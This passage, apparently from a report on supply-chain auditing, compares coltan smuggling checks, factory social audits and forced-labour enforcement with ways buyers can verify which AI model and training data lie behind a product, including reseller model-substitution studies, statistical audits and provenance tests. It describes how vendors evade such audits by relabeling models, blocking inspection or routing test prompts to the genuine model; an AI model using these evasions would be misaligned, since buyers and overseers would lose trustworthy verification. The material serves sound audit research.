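A suspended exporter could also join another scheme. Philbert Trading Minerals began working with Better Mining, a rival to ITSCI, the same month ITSCI suspended it. When Sunrise stopped exporting, Space Mining, a new company that listed the same address in its documents, began selling coltan to three of Sunrise's former customers. It also worked with Better Mining. Traders told Global Witness that both Philbert and Space Mining had bought Rubaya coltan while working with Better Mining.

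Better Mining denied that it had tagged any coltan connected to the conflict. It said that it had not decided whether to accept Sunrise and had given it no tags. It said its process includes checks on new members, monitoring at the mines, control over who receives tags and third-party audits. It also said that Global Witness had not shown that coltan connected to the conflict entered its system, and asked for more detailed data. That request is fair, because testimony that an exporter bought smuggled coltan does not prove which bags it went into. But Better Mining publishes neither its members' names nor the risks it finds, so outsiders have little chance of supplying the proof.

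### Quantities, ore grade and chemistry

Some of the best evidence about Rubaya did not require anyone to be honest about where a bag came from.

Rwanda's official coltan exports grew from 1,046 tonnes in 2021 to 2,743 tonnes in 2025, according to central bank figures reproduced by Global Witness. New or improved mines could in principle explain the growth, and Rwanda's development board claimed a yearly output of 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of tin, tantalum and tungsten ores combined. Mining Weekly's *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at unprecedented levels, UN says* (2025) reports that UN experts found this claim contradicted data from Rwanda's own statistics institute, independent geological studies and an industry monitor. A Rwandan government spokesperson replied that the country has a regulated mining sector and has invested in processing.

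National totals can show that smuggling is happening, but identifying who is doing it requires figures for each mine and exporter. When Space Mining joined ITSCI in 2024, the scheme itself assessed that three of the company's four suppliers were providing significantly more ore than their recorded production. Hillside Mining Company, which had never exported before, shipped 108 tonnes between March and September 2025, making it Rwanda's third-largest coltan exporter for those months. Neither case proves smuggling, because a new mine can grow quickly, but each gives an auditor a specific place to visit. Rwanda does not publish production by mine, which makes such checks much harder for anyone outside the schemes.

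A second signal is the ore's grade, or the share of it that is tantalum. Laboratories measure the grade before export because it affects the price. Global Witness saw a result of over 41% for one sample, much higher than is typical for Rwandan coltan. The laboratory declined to comment. Checking the grade costs almost nothing because the exporter has already paid for the measurement. But smugglers can easily defeat the check by mixing rich Congolese ore with poorer Rwandan ore to bring the average down to a normal level.

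The third signal is the ore's chemistry. The minerals and trace elements in coltan vary by deposit, and German scientists have developed a test that uses these differences to check where a sample was mined. An investigator would compare a sample from the bag with reference samples from the mine named in its papers. If they do not match, the papers are probably wrong. Laboratories similarly use isotope tests to check where cotton was grown.

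An anonymous expert told Global Witness that Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply the test and that nobody has ever used it for its intended purpose. Rwanda questioned the test's reliability, although scientists broadly accept it as precise. One anonymous source is weak evidence of repeated refusals, but Rwanda's government earns a 5% tax on mineral exports, which gives it an obvious reason not to want the results.

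Some traders say they already use chemistry of this kind. Halcyon, a trading company in the United Arab Emirates, denied having bought Rubaya coltan in 2023 and referred to "geo-fingerprinting" of its purchases from North Kivu. An outsider who doesn't know who took the samples, or from which bags, has to trust Halcyon's account of the test much as they would trust its answers to a questionnaire, so someone independent needs to choose the bags.

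A well-run origin test can show that coltan came from Rubaya, but presumably cannot distinguish ore mined there in 2022, before M23 seized the area, from ore mined in 2025. An exporter could therefore claim to be selling old stock. To refute that, investigators would need storage records or would have to notice that the supposed old stock was not running out.

### Knowing the supplier but not the source

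Companies and investigators were much better at naming the businesses in the chain than at detecting wrongdoing by them. Many manufacturers could list their smelters, and the exporters and traders appeared in customs data. But these names did not show whether a particular bag of minerals had come from a legal Rwandan mine or from one that M23 controlled. The smuggling happened before the exporter's paperwork began, so even a complete set of documents from Kigali to the capacitor could not reveal it.

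The smelters' names were still valuable because outsiders could connect their own evidence to them. Global Witness could link smugglers' accounts to the supply chains of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia only because those companies publish the names of their smelters. Apple and some others stopped doing so in their 2024 reports to the SEC, which makes such work harder. To catch violators, a regime should therefore require companies to publish their suppliers' names and let one independent body total each mine's sales across all buyers.

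An AI vendor may likewise be able to name the broker that sold it a set of photographs, and show a contract and an invoice. The paperwork would look the same whether the broker had licensed the photographs or scraped them unlawfully. A buyer would have to examine the photographs themselves or find the people in them to tell the difference.

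## Identifying the model and data behind an AI product

Several companies may have contributed to a single AI product, much as several mines contribute to a smelter's output. Suppose a city council buys a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit. Beneath the chatbot there may be five layers:

- Training data: text and images that someone collected from websites, archives or data brokers.
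- Base model: a general-purpose model that a large developer trained on that data.
- Further training, often called fine-tuning: another company adjusts the base model with its own examples.
- Hosting: a cloud company runs the model and answers requests through an API, a connection that lets one program use another.
- Resale: a reseller buys access to the hosted model and sells it to the firm that makes the chatbot.

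The council signs a contract with the chatbot firm and sees only the firm's name and logo. Public records of the model and data behind the product are patchy. Hugging Face lets developers state which base model they started from, but *modelDNA* (2026) reports that nobody verifies the entry and that over 60% of models document no base model.

A vendor can also replace the model in an afternoon without changing the product's name, price or appearance, so a check before the sale covers only the model in use at the time.

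### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

On 19 March 2026 the American company Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* attributed the model's quality to "our first continued pretraining run" but did not name the existing model that Cursor had trained further. That model was Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released for anyone to download.

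According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer known as Fynn identified the model behind Composer 2 within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a program that displays each request and found a model identifier beginning "kimi-k2p5-rl". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to employees of Moonshot, which develops Kimi.

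Cursor soon acknowledged the base model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into Kimi, and the rest into Cursor's own training. A co-founder called the omission "a miss". In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and confirmed that it had authorised access through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Cursor later named the base model in Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, which describes how the company trained Composer 2.

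Cursor had permission to use Kimi, a Chinese model, though VentureBeat suggests that it may not at first have met the licence's attribution terms. Cursor's silence about using Kimi mattered more to its roughly 50,000 business customers, because any with a rule against Chinese models could have broken it without knowing.

The discovery depended on an oversight. Cursor's previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of inspection, and the company quickly blocked it in Composer 2 as well. If its engineers had called the model "composer-2-fast", the name Fynn saw would not have identified the underlying model. Changing a label is about the easiest way to conceal a model, so a vendor that knows it is using a forbidden one will probably do it. Reading the traffic is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and catches careless vendors, but nobody can estimate its detection rate from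 cases like this one, because the cases that become public are those where the vendor left the label on.

Publicity improved disclosure of the base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the next version, Composer 2.5, as another descendant of Kimi K2.5, but lists the model's additional training as undisclosed.

### Resellers that serve a different model

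Some resellers claim to offer a well-known model through their own accounts, often in countries where its developer does not sell it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs. Developers' terms forbid such resale, so even a reseller that delivers the real model breaks a contract.

The researchers found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 have since closed. The researchers chose three services for their popularity, availability and range of models, then bought access to eight models from each, which made 24 combinations to test.

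The main test, LLMmap, sends a set of questions to the service and finds which known model gives the most similar answers. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was not the model ordered. In another three, it was the right model, but the match was unusually loose. Two of the resellers answered requests for OpenAI's GPT-5 with text that most resembled the output of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, so a buyer could pay for an American model and receive a Chinese one.

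To find out how often LLMmap is wrong, the researchers set up three honest services and three that secretly used a substitute model. The test wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. At that false alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one failure on average, so most of the 11 failures are probably real substitutions. Two look doubtful because the test matched them to a larger and more expensive relative of the model ordered, and a reseller has little reason to make that swap. The 46% failure rate comes from three popular resellers and may not hold for the other 14.

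Even the right model can perform badly when accessed through a reseller. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed LLMmap at all three resellers, but it scored about 37% on medical exam questions through them and 84% through Google. The researchers suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money. Higher prices did not predict better results. Some sellers now display "model verification passed" badges, which are little better than self-certification unless the buyer can see who ran the test and when.

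### Testing whether the claimed model is answering

An outsider who wants to test a service has to treat its answers as a statistical sample, because a language model can answer the same prompt in many ways. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state the problem formally. Let P(y|x) be the probability of answer y to prompt x. The hypothesis that the provider is honest is:

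P_actual(y|x) = P_claimed(y|x) for every prompt x

The alternative hypothesis is that the two differ for at least some prompts. The auditor collects answers and rejects the first hypothesis if the claimed model would be very unlikely to produce them.

Simple methods of identifying the model behind a product don't work well. Asking a model its name fails if the provider has instructed it to give another. Software that recognises writing style can tell model families apart about 98% of the time, but Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from a quantized copy, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. Comparing answers word for word also fails, because even with randomness switched off, commercial services' answers to 100 prompts never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model.

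A dishonest provider can also substitute only some of the answers. If it replaces a share ρ of them, the buyer receives a mixture:

P_actual = (1 − ρ) × P_claimed + ρ × P_substitute

When Cai and colleagues drew 20% of answers from a quantized copy of the model, a standard test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest provider.

Honest providers cause the opposite problem, because they often change a model's answers without changing the model. They choose how random the answers are (the "temperature"), penalise repeated words and add hidden instructions, often without telling anyone. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the broader hypothesis that the claimed model could have produced the answers under at least one ordinary combination of settings. Its audit has four steps.

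1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and keeps one answer to each.
2. Using a local copy of the claimed model, the auditor calculates how improbable each answer is. Each token (a word or part of one) has a surprisal s, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. If H is the surprisal the model would produce on average at that point, and σ² is its variance, the answer's score is z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ². A typical answer scores near zero.
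3. The auditor adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the 200 scores centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of settings that shift every answer together.
4. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the provider if there are too many. The limit comes from simulated audits of honest providers under 16 to 19 combinations of settings.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 honest services offering two open models, and the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then built mixtures in which 10% of the answers came from a substitute. The audit detected at least 69% of these in 13 of 16 set-ups, and the median detection rate was 99%. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a specialised chip.

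The hardest substitute to detect was the previous version of the same model. With short answers from one provider, the detection rate was 33% and rose to 62% with 400 prompts. With long answers from the developer's own platform, it was zero, even with more prompts.

An example shows why similarity between models matters so much. Suppose the auditor sends 200 prompts and flags a provider that returns more than seven atypical answers. Mei and colleagues used that limit for one of the models, but the other numbers here are invented. The chance that an answer is atypical is 1.5% if it comes from the advertised model, 10% if it comes from a closely related model, and 40% if it comes from a very different one.

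| What the provider does | Average number of atypical answers | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the claimed model every time | 3.0 | 1% |
| Replaces 10% with a very different model | 10.7 | 84% |
| Replaces 5% with a very different model | 6.9 | 38% |
| Replaces 10% with a close relative | 4.7 | 10% |

If 5% of providers cheat, and the cheaters all use the very different model for 10% of answers, about 80% of flagged providers are cheating. A clean result lowers the chance that a provider is cheating from 5% to less than 1%. If the cheaters all use the close relative instead, about a third of flagged providers are cheating, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 4.6%.

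When an audit flags a service, the provider still needs to explain why. One service that openly adds its own instructions to every request failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. When Mei and colleagues left word-repetition penalties and similar settings out of their simulations, they wrongly flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of short-answer audits.

API-TAIL also requires a copy of the claimed model, which outsiders can't get for closed models such as GPT-5. They have to compare the provider's answers with those from the developer's official service, as the reseller study did. A provider that recognises an audit can evade it by sending the test prompts to the genuine model. Buyers can make audits harder to recognise by drawing test prompts from their own everyday requests and spreading them over several weeks.

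### Tests for descent from a base model

Cursor never claimed that Composer 2 was another company's model, so there was no claim to test. A buyer with a list of forbidden models needs to know whether a product is derived from one of them.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model is derived from another. The test sends both models short random prompts with no obvious continuation and measures how often they choose the same next word, then repeats the comparison with unrelated models. Suppose a product agrees with Kimi on 55% of 1,000 prompts and with the most similar unrelated model on 35%. Chance could account for only a few percentage points of that gap, so the product probably descends from Kimi. In trials on more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the models it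 flagged were derived.

A newer method, described in *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the suspected parent model gets wrong in an unusual way, and checks whether the product gives the same wrong answers. Across 770 pairs of models, it detected 88% of the related pairs with a false alarm rate of 1%. Four older methods, including the next-word comparison, detected 7–19% at the same false alarm rate. Much of the gap came from differences in how the researchers formatted the prompts for each model. When they used the same plain format throughout, the best older result rose to 82%.

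With a 1% false alarm rate and independent errors, a buyer who checks a product against 20 forbidden models has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the product uses none of them. Zhang, Safronov and Martin themselves advise against using a score as the only basis for enforcement.

It is unclear whether either method would have identified Composer 2 under another name. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the largest models in the Stemma study had 14 billion. Cursor also did far more additional training than most companies do, and Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy retraining can erase the resemblance to the original model. Both studies assume the vendor is not trying to evade the test. A vendor that knew Stemma drew its questions from a public exam set could train its model to answer them differently, though an auditor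 could write private questions in response.

An auditor who can examine the model's weights has better evidence. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compared weights and perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models in their benchmarks. *modelDNA* describes a tool that needs only 100–300 megabytes of a model's files, whereas a full download might be 15 gigabytes. Few vendors will give their weights to a customer, but a large buyer could require the vendor to let an independent laboratory examine them on the vendor's premises and report only the result.

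The contract has to define carefully what counts as "derived from" another model. A company can train a new model on another model's answers without copying any weights, a process called distillation. Stemma counts the distilled model as related to the original, while Thakur and Khoury's method is designed to treat it as unrelated. The same product could therefore violate a ban on products "derived from" DeepSeek under one test and comply under the other.

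Buyers also need to repeat the test after updates. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives the example of a customer that hires a vendor to fine-tune a specified model and needs to know whether later versions still come from it. The paper's method reconstructs a whole family tree, including models fine-tuned from other fine-tuned models, but it uses the probabilities that models assign to given answers, which many commercial services don't reveal.

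### Proof from the hardware

Hardware attestation replaces statistical inference with a signed statement from the chip that runs the model. Some recent processors, including Nvidia's, have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's operator cannot secretly alter. A buyer could use it as follows:

1. The model's developer publishes a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
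2. The provider loads the model into the protected area.
3. The hardware measures the software and weights and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The buyer checks the signature, compares the hash with the published one, and makes sure that its requests go to that machine.

The slowdown is modest. When Cai and colleagues ran a small model this way on one Nvidia chip, it produced text 15% more slowly with a single request and 3% more slowly with 64 at once. The buyer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the serving software has to be open to inspection. The provider also has to agree to all this, and a dishonest one won't unless the contract requires it.

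Attestation would be very effective against the resellers, because GLM-4-9B cannot have the same hash as GPT-5. It would have been much less useful in Cursor's case, because further training changes the weights. Composer 2 therefore has its own hash, and a valid signature would confirm only that Cursor was running Composer 2. Someone would also have to attest or audit the training to establish which model Composer 2 came from.

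### Forbidden training data

Showing that a vendor used forbidden data is even harder. The EU bans untargeted scraping to build face-recognition databases, and such a database can sometimes provide evidence against its owner. The American company Clearview AI scraped billions of photographs from websites, and its search results show the matching pictures with links to their source pages. An investigator with access to such a product can search for a few volunteers' faces and ask whether the company had any right to the pictures.

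A vendor might train an age-estimation model on scraped photographs of faces, which may break data protection law or a contract. The finished model need not contain the photographs, so auditors usually cannot match it to a particular picture as they can trace coltan to its deposit by its chemistry.

Researchers can look for weak evidence that a language model was trained on a particular text by measuring the probability the model gives it. Models tend to give a higher probability to text from their training data than to similar text they weren't trained on. But a high probability may only mean that the text is easy to predict, and the auditor rarely has an otherwise identical model, trained without that text, for comparison.

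*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) avoids this problem by using the order of the training data. Developers usually shuffle the data, and text from late in training tends to leave a stronger trace in the model. If a suspect model's probabilities follow one developer's random order, the match is very unlikely to be chance. In one test, even after further training on 544 billion tokens, the odds that an unrelated model would produce such strong evidence were less than one in ten billion. However, the test used 64 million tokens of queries, roughly the length of 500 novels.

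The method can help a developer that kept its training records and suspects someone of copying its model, but not a person whose photograph a vendor scraped, because only the vendor knows whether it used the pictures and in what order.

A website could prepare evidence in advance by creating, for example, 2,000 artificial faces, publishing a random half among its real photographs, and keeping the others private. If a model's outputs later indicated more familiarity with the published faces than with the private ones, the site would have good evidence that someone had trained the model on its pages. This would work only if the site published the faces before the scraping, the vendor failed to filter them out, and the model's outputs were detailed enough to measure the difference.

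Most buyers will have to examine the vendor's records. An auditor can pick 100 photographs at random from the vendor's dataset, trace each to its source and ask for the licence or consent. A dishonest vendor may present a clean dataset that it did not use, so the auditor should also compare the dataset's size with the training logs. If the logs record two million different images and the vendor produces only 300,000, the auditor can ask where the other 1.7 million came from.

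## Auditing workplaces for forced labour and other abuses

In social auditing, private firms inspect workplaces to check how workers are treated. The practice developed when clothing brands such as Gap and Benetton promised to police their suppliers, and it was modelled on financial auditing, according to Type Investigations' *The Factory Oversight Industry Protects Profits Not People* (2020). Factory auditors compare payrolls with time cards, much as an auditor of an AI vendor can compare its dataset with its training logs. Some AI suppliers, such as data-labelling firms, can face social audits themselves. Researchers have measured how often suppliers mislead social auditors, but nobody has measured how often AI vendors mislead their auditors.

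### One day at a factory

Suppose a clothing brand requires an audit of a factory with 600 workers. The factory picks an audit firm, pays it $1,000 and learns the date two weeks ahead. Two auditors have one day on site. The timetable below is invented, but auditors, workers and consultants have described all the tricks in the last column.

| Time | What the auditors do | What a dishonest factory does |
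|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Meet the managers and explain the visit | Has already unlocked the fire exits and cleared the aisles |
| 9:30 | Walk through the workshop, stores and dormitory | Hides under-age workers, or does half the sewing at a site the auditors never see |
| 11:00 | Check time cards, payroll and contracts for a sample of workers | Hands over a second set of books with legal hours and wages |
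| 14:00 | Interview about 20 workers on the premises | Has told the workers what to say |
| 16:00 | Go through the findings with the managers | Presses the auditors to drop the worst ones |

*Uncovering Audit Deception* (Broach, 2022) describes a 14-year-old at an Indian spinning mill who said she spent one audit locked in a room with other teenagers. Broach works for Transparentem, a non-profit that found evidence of audit deception at nearly 20 garment factories and mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. Workers at these sites described colleagues hiding in bathrooms, a warehouse and a cellar. Several of the companies denied the allegations.

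Factories can also buy help to deceive auditors. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) draws on interviews with 20 current or former auditors and describes consultants who forge records and coach staff before an audit. *Crisis of Confidence* (Coca, 2022) mentions software that creates documents for an entire fictitious workforce in minutes.

Hidden subcontractors are even harder to find. A consultant told Coca that Chinese suppliers commonly keep an official factory for auditors and do half or more of the work elsewhere. An auditor could expose this by comparing the factory's sales with what its machines can produce, but the consultant said checking capacity isn't the auditor's job.

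Workers often have their own reasons to lie. If the factory fails the audit, the brand may withdraw its orders, and they may lose their jobs. One auditor told Human Rights Watch that he gets around coaching by asking workers whether they visited the pagoda on Sunday, a question that workers coached to deny overtime may not have prepared for.

Even when auditors find an abuse, the buyer may not hear of it. An auditor in Myanmar submitted a report with more than 20 findings, and her supervisor returned it with nine because the brand wanted the factory to pass. In the campaign report *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers*, Canning (2025) accuses the audit firm Intertek of writing up one audit of a Thai clothing factory in three different ways to suit its client. A lawsuit in Britain over the factory's treatment of its workers was ongoing when Canning wrote.

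Some of the best evidence of how much abuse audits miss comes from the audit firm ELEVATE. In Bangladesh, 30% of the workers it surveyed said they had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment. Over the same period, its audits there reported inhumane treatment, a category that includes sexual harassment, at a rate of 0.18%. In India the figures were 28% and 0.8%.

The two measures differ, since one counts workers and the other counts audit findings. But a single victim makes a factory a violator, so the share of factories with harassment should be at least as high as the share of workers who report it. If the surveyed factories resembled the audited ones, the audits' detection rate for harassment was below 1% in Bangladesh and below 3% in India. ELEVATE acknowledges that social audits are not designed to detect harassment or forced labour.

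### False records in 45% of audits

Sarosh Kuruvilla and colleagues at Cornell University examined 40,458 factory audits and reported in The Conversation that about 45% were based on falsified or unreliable information. The share was more than half in China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits. The Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers’ plight ‘worse than ever’* gives a lower overall figure of 41% across 12 countries and reports that the data came from one unnamed audit company and covered 2011 to 2017.

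China and India accounted for 78% of the audits, so the overall figure mostly reflects those two countries. China's rate was more than double that of Bangladesh, Vietnam or Cambodia, according to Coca.

To judge reliability, the researchers compared different auditors' reports on the same factory and checked them against other data. For example, one auditor might report a 48-hour week in March, copied from the factory's time cards, while another reports an average of 70 hours for the same month, so at least one of the reports must be wrong.

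Some inconsistencies are surely honest mistakes, but those should make a factory look worse about as often as better. The unreliable audits showed shorter working hours and much higher compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, which suggests deliberate falsification. The method can miss fraud, because a factory that forges all its records consistently would look reliable.

The 45% is not the share of violators that auditors missed. An auditor who notices forged time cards has detected a violation, even if nobody can then establish the real hours. And some factories with unreliable records may have had no other serious violations.

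People can die when an audit misses a violation. In August 2012 the Italian certification company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. A fire there the next month killed more than 250 people. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids, trapped some of them. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, so an auditor could not have foreseen it, but an auditor who tried the doors on a normal working day could have found them locked.

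### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to make auditors more truthful comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

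Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
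3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the fund paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also re-inspected some of the plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

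The first two rows of the table give the results for all pollutants together. The last row is the second divided by the first, which is the detection rate if every breach the auditors reported was real.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to the engineers | 44% | 39% |
| Readings above the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Implied detection rate, at most | 35% | 86% |

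Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. Plants knew when auditors would come and may have run cleaner that day, which would explain part of the gap between auditors' and engineers' readings. But plants under both systems had this warning, so it can't explain the difference between the systems.

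Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings, so these plants risked the most from an honest report.

Because the researchers introduced the first three changes together, they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. A more recent laboratory-style experiment, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, separated choosing an auditor from paying one. Participants who played auditors were more lenient if the supplier had both chosen and paid them, but not if it had only paid them.

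If that holds outside the experiment, the AI companies that signed the White House Accord could keep paying their auditors, as long as someone else chose them. Re-inspection would be harder to copy, because a second team testing a model would need the same version and the same access, whereas an engineer can take a second sample from the same chimney.

### Which factory auditors report more

Factory audits have no equivalent of the engineers' readings, so researchers compare auditors with one another instead. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large audit firm between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The researchers compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for the year, the size of the audit team and other factors. The main differences were:

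- 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did;
- 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before;
- 6% more from all-female teams than from all-male ones, and 7% more from mixed teams;
- one extra violation, on average, for every seven additional training courses that the team's best-trained member had taken.

Longer-serving auditors also recorded more violations, though each extra year of service added less than the one before. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference. The audit firm assigned auditors by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending particular ones to the worst factories.

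These effects are small compared with those in Gujarat. Paying the auditor differently changed the count by about half a violation, and many of the items on the list were problems such as unmarked aisles and poor toilets. A team that records more violations of this kind may be no better at finding forced labour.

A brand's own auditors may detect more violations than outside firms. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, found this at a global clothing brand. The outside firms did better where the brand's own auditors also worked in the same market, and where the brand rotated firms between visits. In a separate chapter, remote audits of management systems recorded fewer violations than in-person audits. This is a concern for buyers who rely on ISO 42001 certificates, because a certifier can review much of an AI vendor's paperwork by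 video call.

### When the state imposes the labour

All these improvements depend on an auditor finding someone willing to tell the truth. Auditors cannot count on this in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where the government has put Uyghurs and other minorities into forced-labour programmes. Police watch the population closely, and a worker who complains to an auditor is accusing the state. The US State Department has warned that surveillance and harassment of auditors are likely to make audits there unreliable.

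Suppose an auditor asks 50 workers whether they took their jobs freely, in a country where the government has silenced workers, local journalists, unions and campaign groups. If all 50 would say yes whether or not it was true, the auditor learns nothing from their answers, and more interviews wouldn't help. The auditor couldn't get the information from the other groups either.

In 2020 four large audit firms, Bureau Veritas, TÜV SÜD, Sumerra and RINA, told *The Wall Street Journal* that they had stopped working in Xinjiang. Observers took this as an admission that the firms could not audit accurately there because of the policing and the lack of access to factories. In 2021 the Chinese authorities raided and closed the Shenzhen affiliate of Verité, a non-profit that had audited Apple's suppliers. The authorities gave no reason, but many observers suspected a link to its research on Uyghur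 labour.

Leaving Xinjiang did not rule out forced labour, because the government also moves Uyghur workers to other provinces. After a tip about forced labour, the consultant Kate Larsen carried out an unannounced audit in Guangdong, about 2,000 miles away, with interpreters and auditors who knew the signs. She found around 100 Uyghurs in a workforce of 5,000. They could not leave the premises, and their dormitory was locked at night. Larsen told Coca that perhaps 80% of audits are done poorly.

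An auditor's refusal to give an opinion is useful if the buyer treats it as a finding. Canning notes that the industry has never agreed on when an auditor should refuse, and that some firms still offered audits in Xinjiang. A supplier can therefore look for another firm if one turns it down.

### The American presumption

Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, customs officers presume that any goods linked to Xinjiang or to a listed company were made with forced labour, so a lack of evidence counts against the importer.

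Take a shirt sewn in Vietnam from Chinese yarn. Goods from a third country are covered if the materials are tied to Xinjiang at any level, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing* explains. If customs stops the shirts, the importer has two ways to get them released:

- It can show that the law does not apply, with purchase orders, invoices and transport records that follow the cotton from a farm outside Xinjiang through the gin, the spinner and the weaver to the sewing factory.
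- It can accept that the cotton came from Xinjiang and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that nobody was forced to produce it. This is close to impossible, because no auditor can collect such evidence there.

The presumption reverses the incentives of the conflict-minerals rule, under which a company has met its obligations once it tells the SEC that it could not determine where its tantalum came from. An importer that says it could not determine where its cotton came from loses the shipment, so it now has a reason to choose suppliers that keep good records and drop those that don't.

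Presuming that goods were made with forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise causes more false alarms. An honest importer may lose its goods because its spinner threw away the invoices. A government could write a similar rule for AI, presuming that a product descends from a forbidden model unless the vendor produces its training records or lets a laboratory examine the weights. Small vendors that bought their model from a reseller would often be unable to do either, even if the model was permitted.

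The latest totals, from the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), cover October 2024 to April 2026. In that period, customs detained 17,651 shipments under the Act and denied entry to 10,959 (62%). It had released the others or was still deciding.

US customs now releases a much smaller share of the shipments it stops over suspected forced labour. By December 2023, it had stopped 6,315 shipments and released 43% of them, according to US Customs and Border Protection's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Statistics* (2023). In the year to September 2025, it stopped about 7,325 and eventually released only 6.5%, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

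The totals of 7,325 and 17,651 are hard to reconcile, probably in part because the agency began counting each import transaction separately in 2026, a change described in GHY's *CBP Revamps Forced Labor Website and Updates UFLPA Dashboard*. The value of the goods should depend less on the counting method, and it fell from $2.2 billion in the law's first year and a half to $295 million in the 19 months to April 2026.

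That fall could mean that importers have cleaned up their supply chains, or that customs is enforcing the law less. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In July 2025 customs stopped only 14 shipments, a record low that led CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* to question whether the agency could still prioritize the law.

None of these figures gives a detection rate. Customs may have denied a shipment because the importer kept poor records, and nobody knows how many shipments with Xinjiang inputs it never stopped. Troutman Pepper Locke adds that the statistics don't separate shipments released because the importer proved they were made without forced labour from those released because the law didn't apply. The presumption also covers only goods linked to Xinjiang or to a listed company, so goods from the Guangdong factory with the locked dormitory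 would escape it unless the factory was on the list or used materials from Xinjiang.

### Testing the cotton

Laboratories can test cotton for evidence of where it grew, without relying on suppliers' documents. Hydrogen, oxygen and carbon each exist in lighter and heavier forms, called isotopes, and their proportions in a cotton plant depend on local rainfall, altitude and temperature. A laboratory measures these proportions in a piece of cloth and compares them with reference samples from known farms. DNA tests can identify the species of cotton, and so expose ordinary cotton sold as expensive pima, but the species doesn't show where the cotton grew, because farmers grow the same species in many countries.

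In 2024 two American testing companies, Stratum Reservoir and Applied DNA Sciences, published isotope test results for 822 cotton products that they had collected over about a year from American and international retailers. They found traces of Xinjiang cotton in 19% of the products. Of these, 57%, or about 11% of all the products tested, had labels that named the United States as the only source of the cotton.

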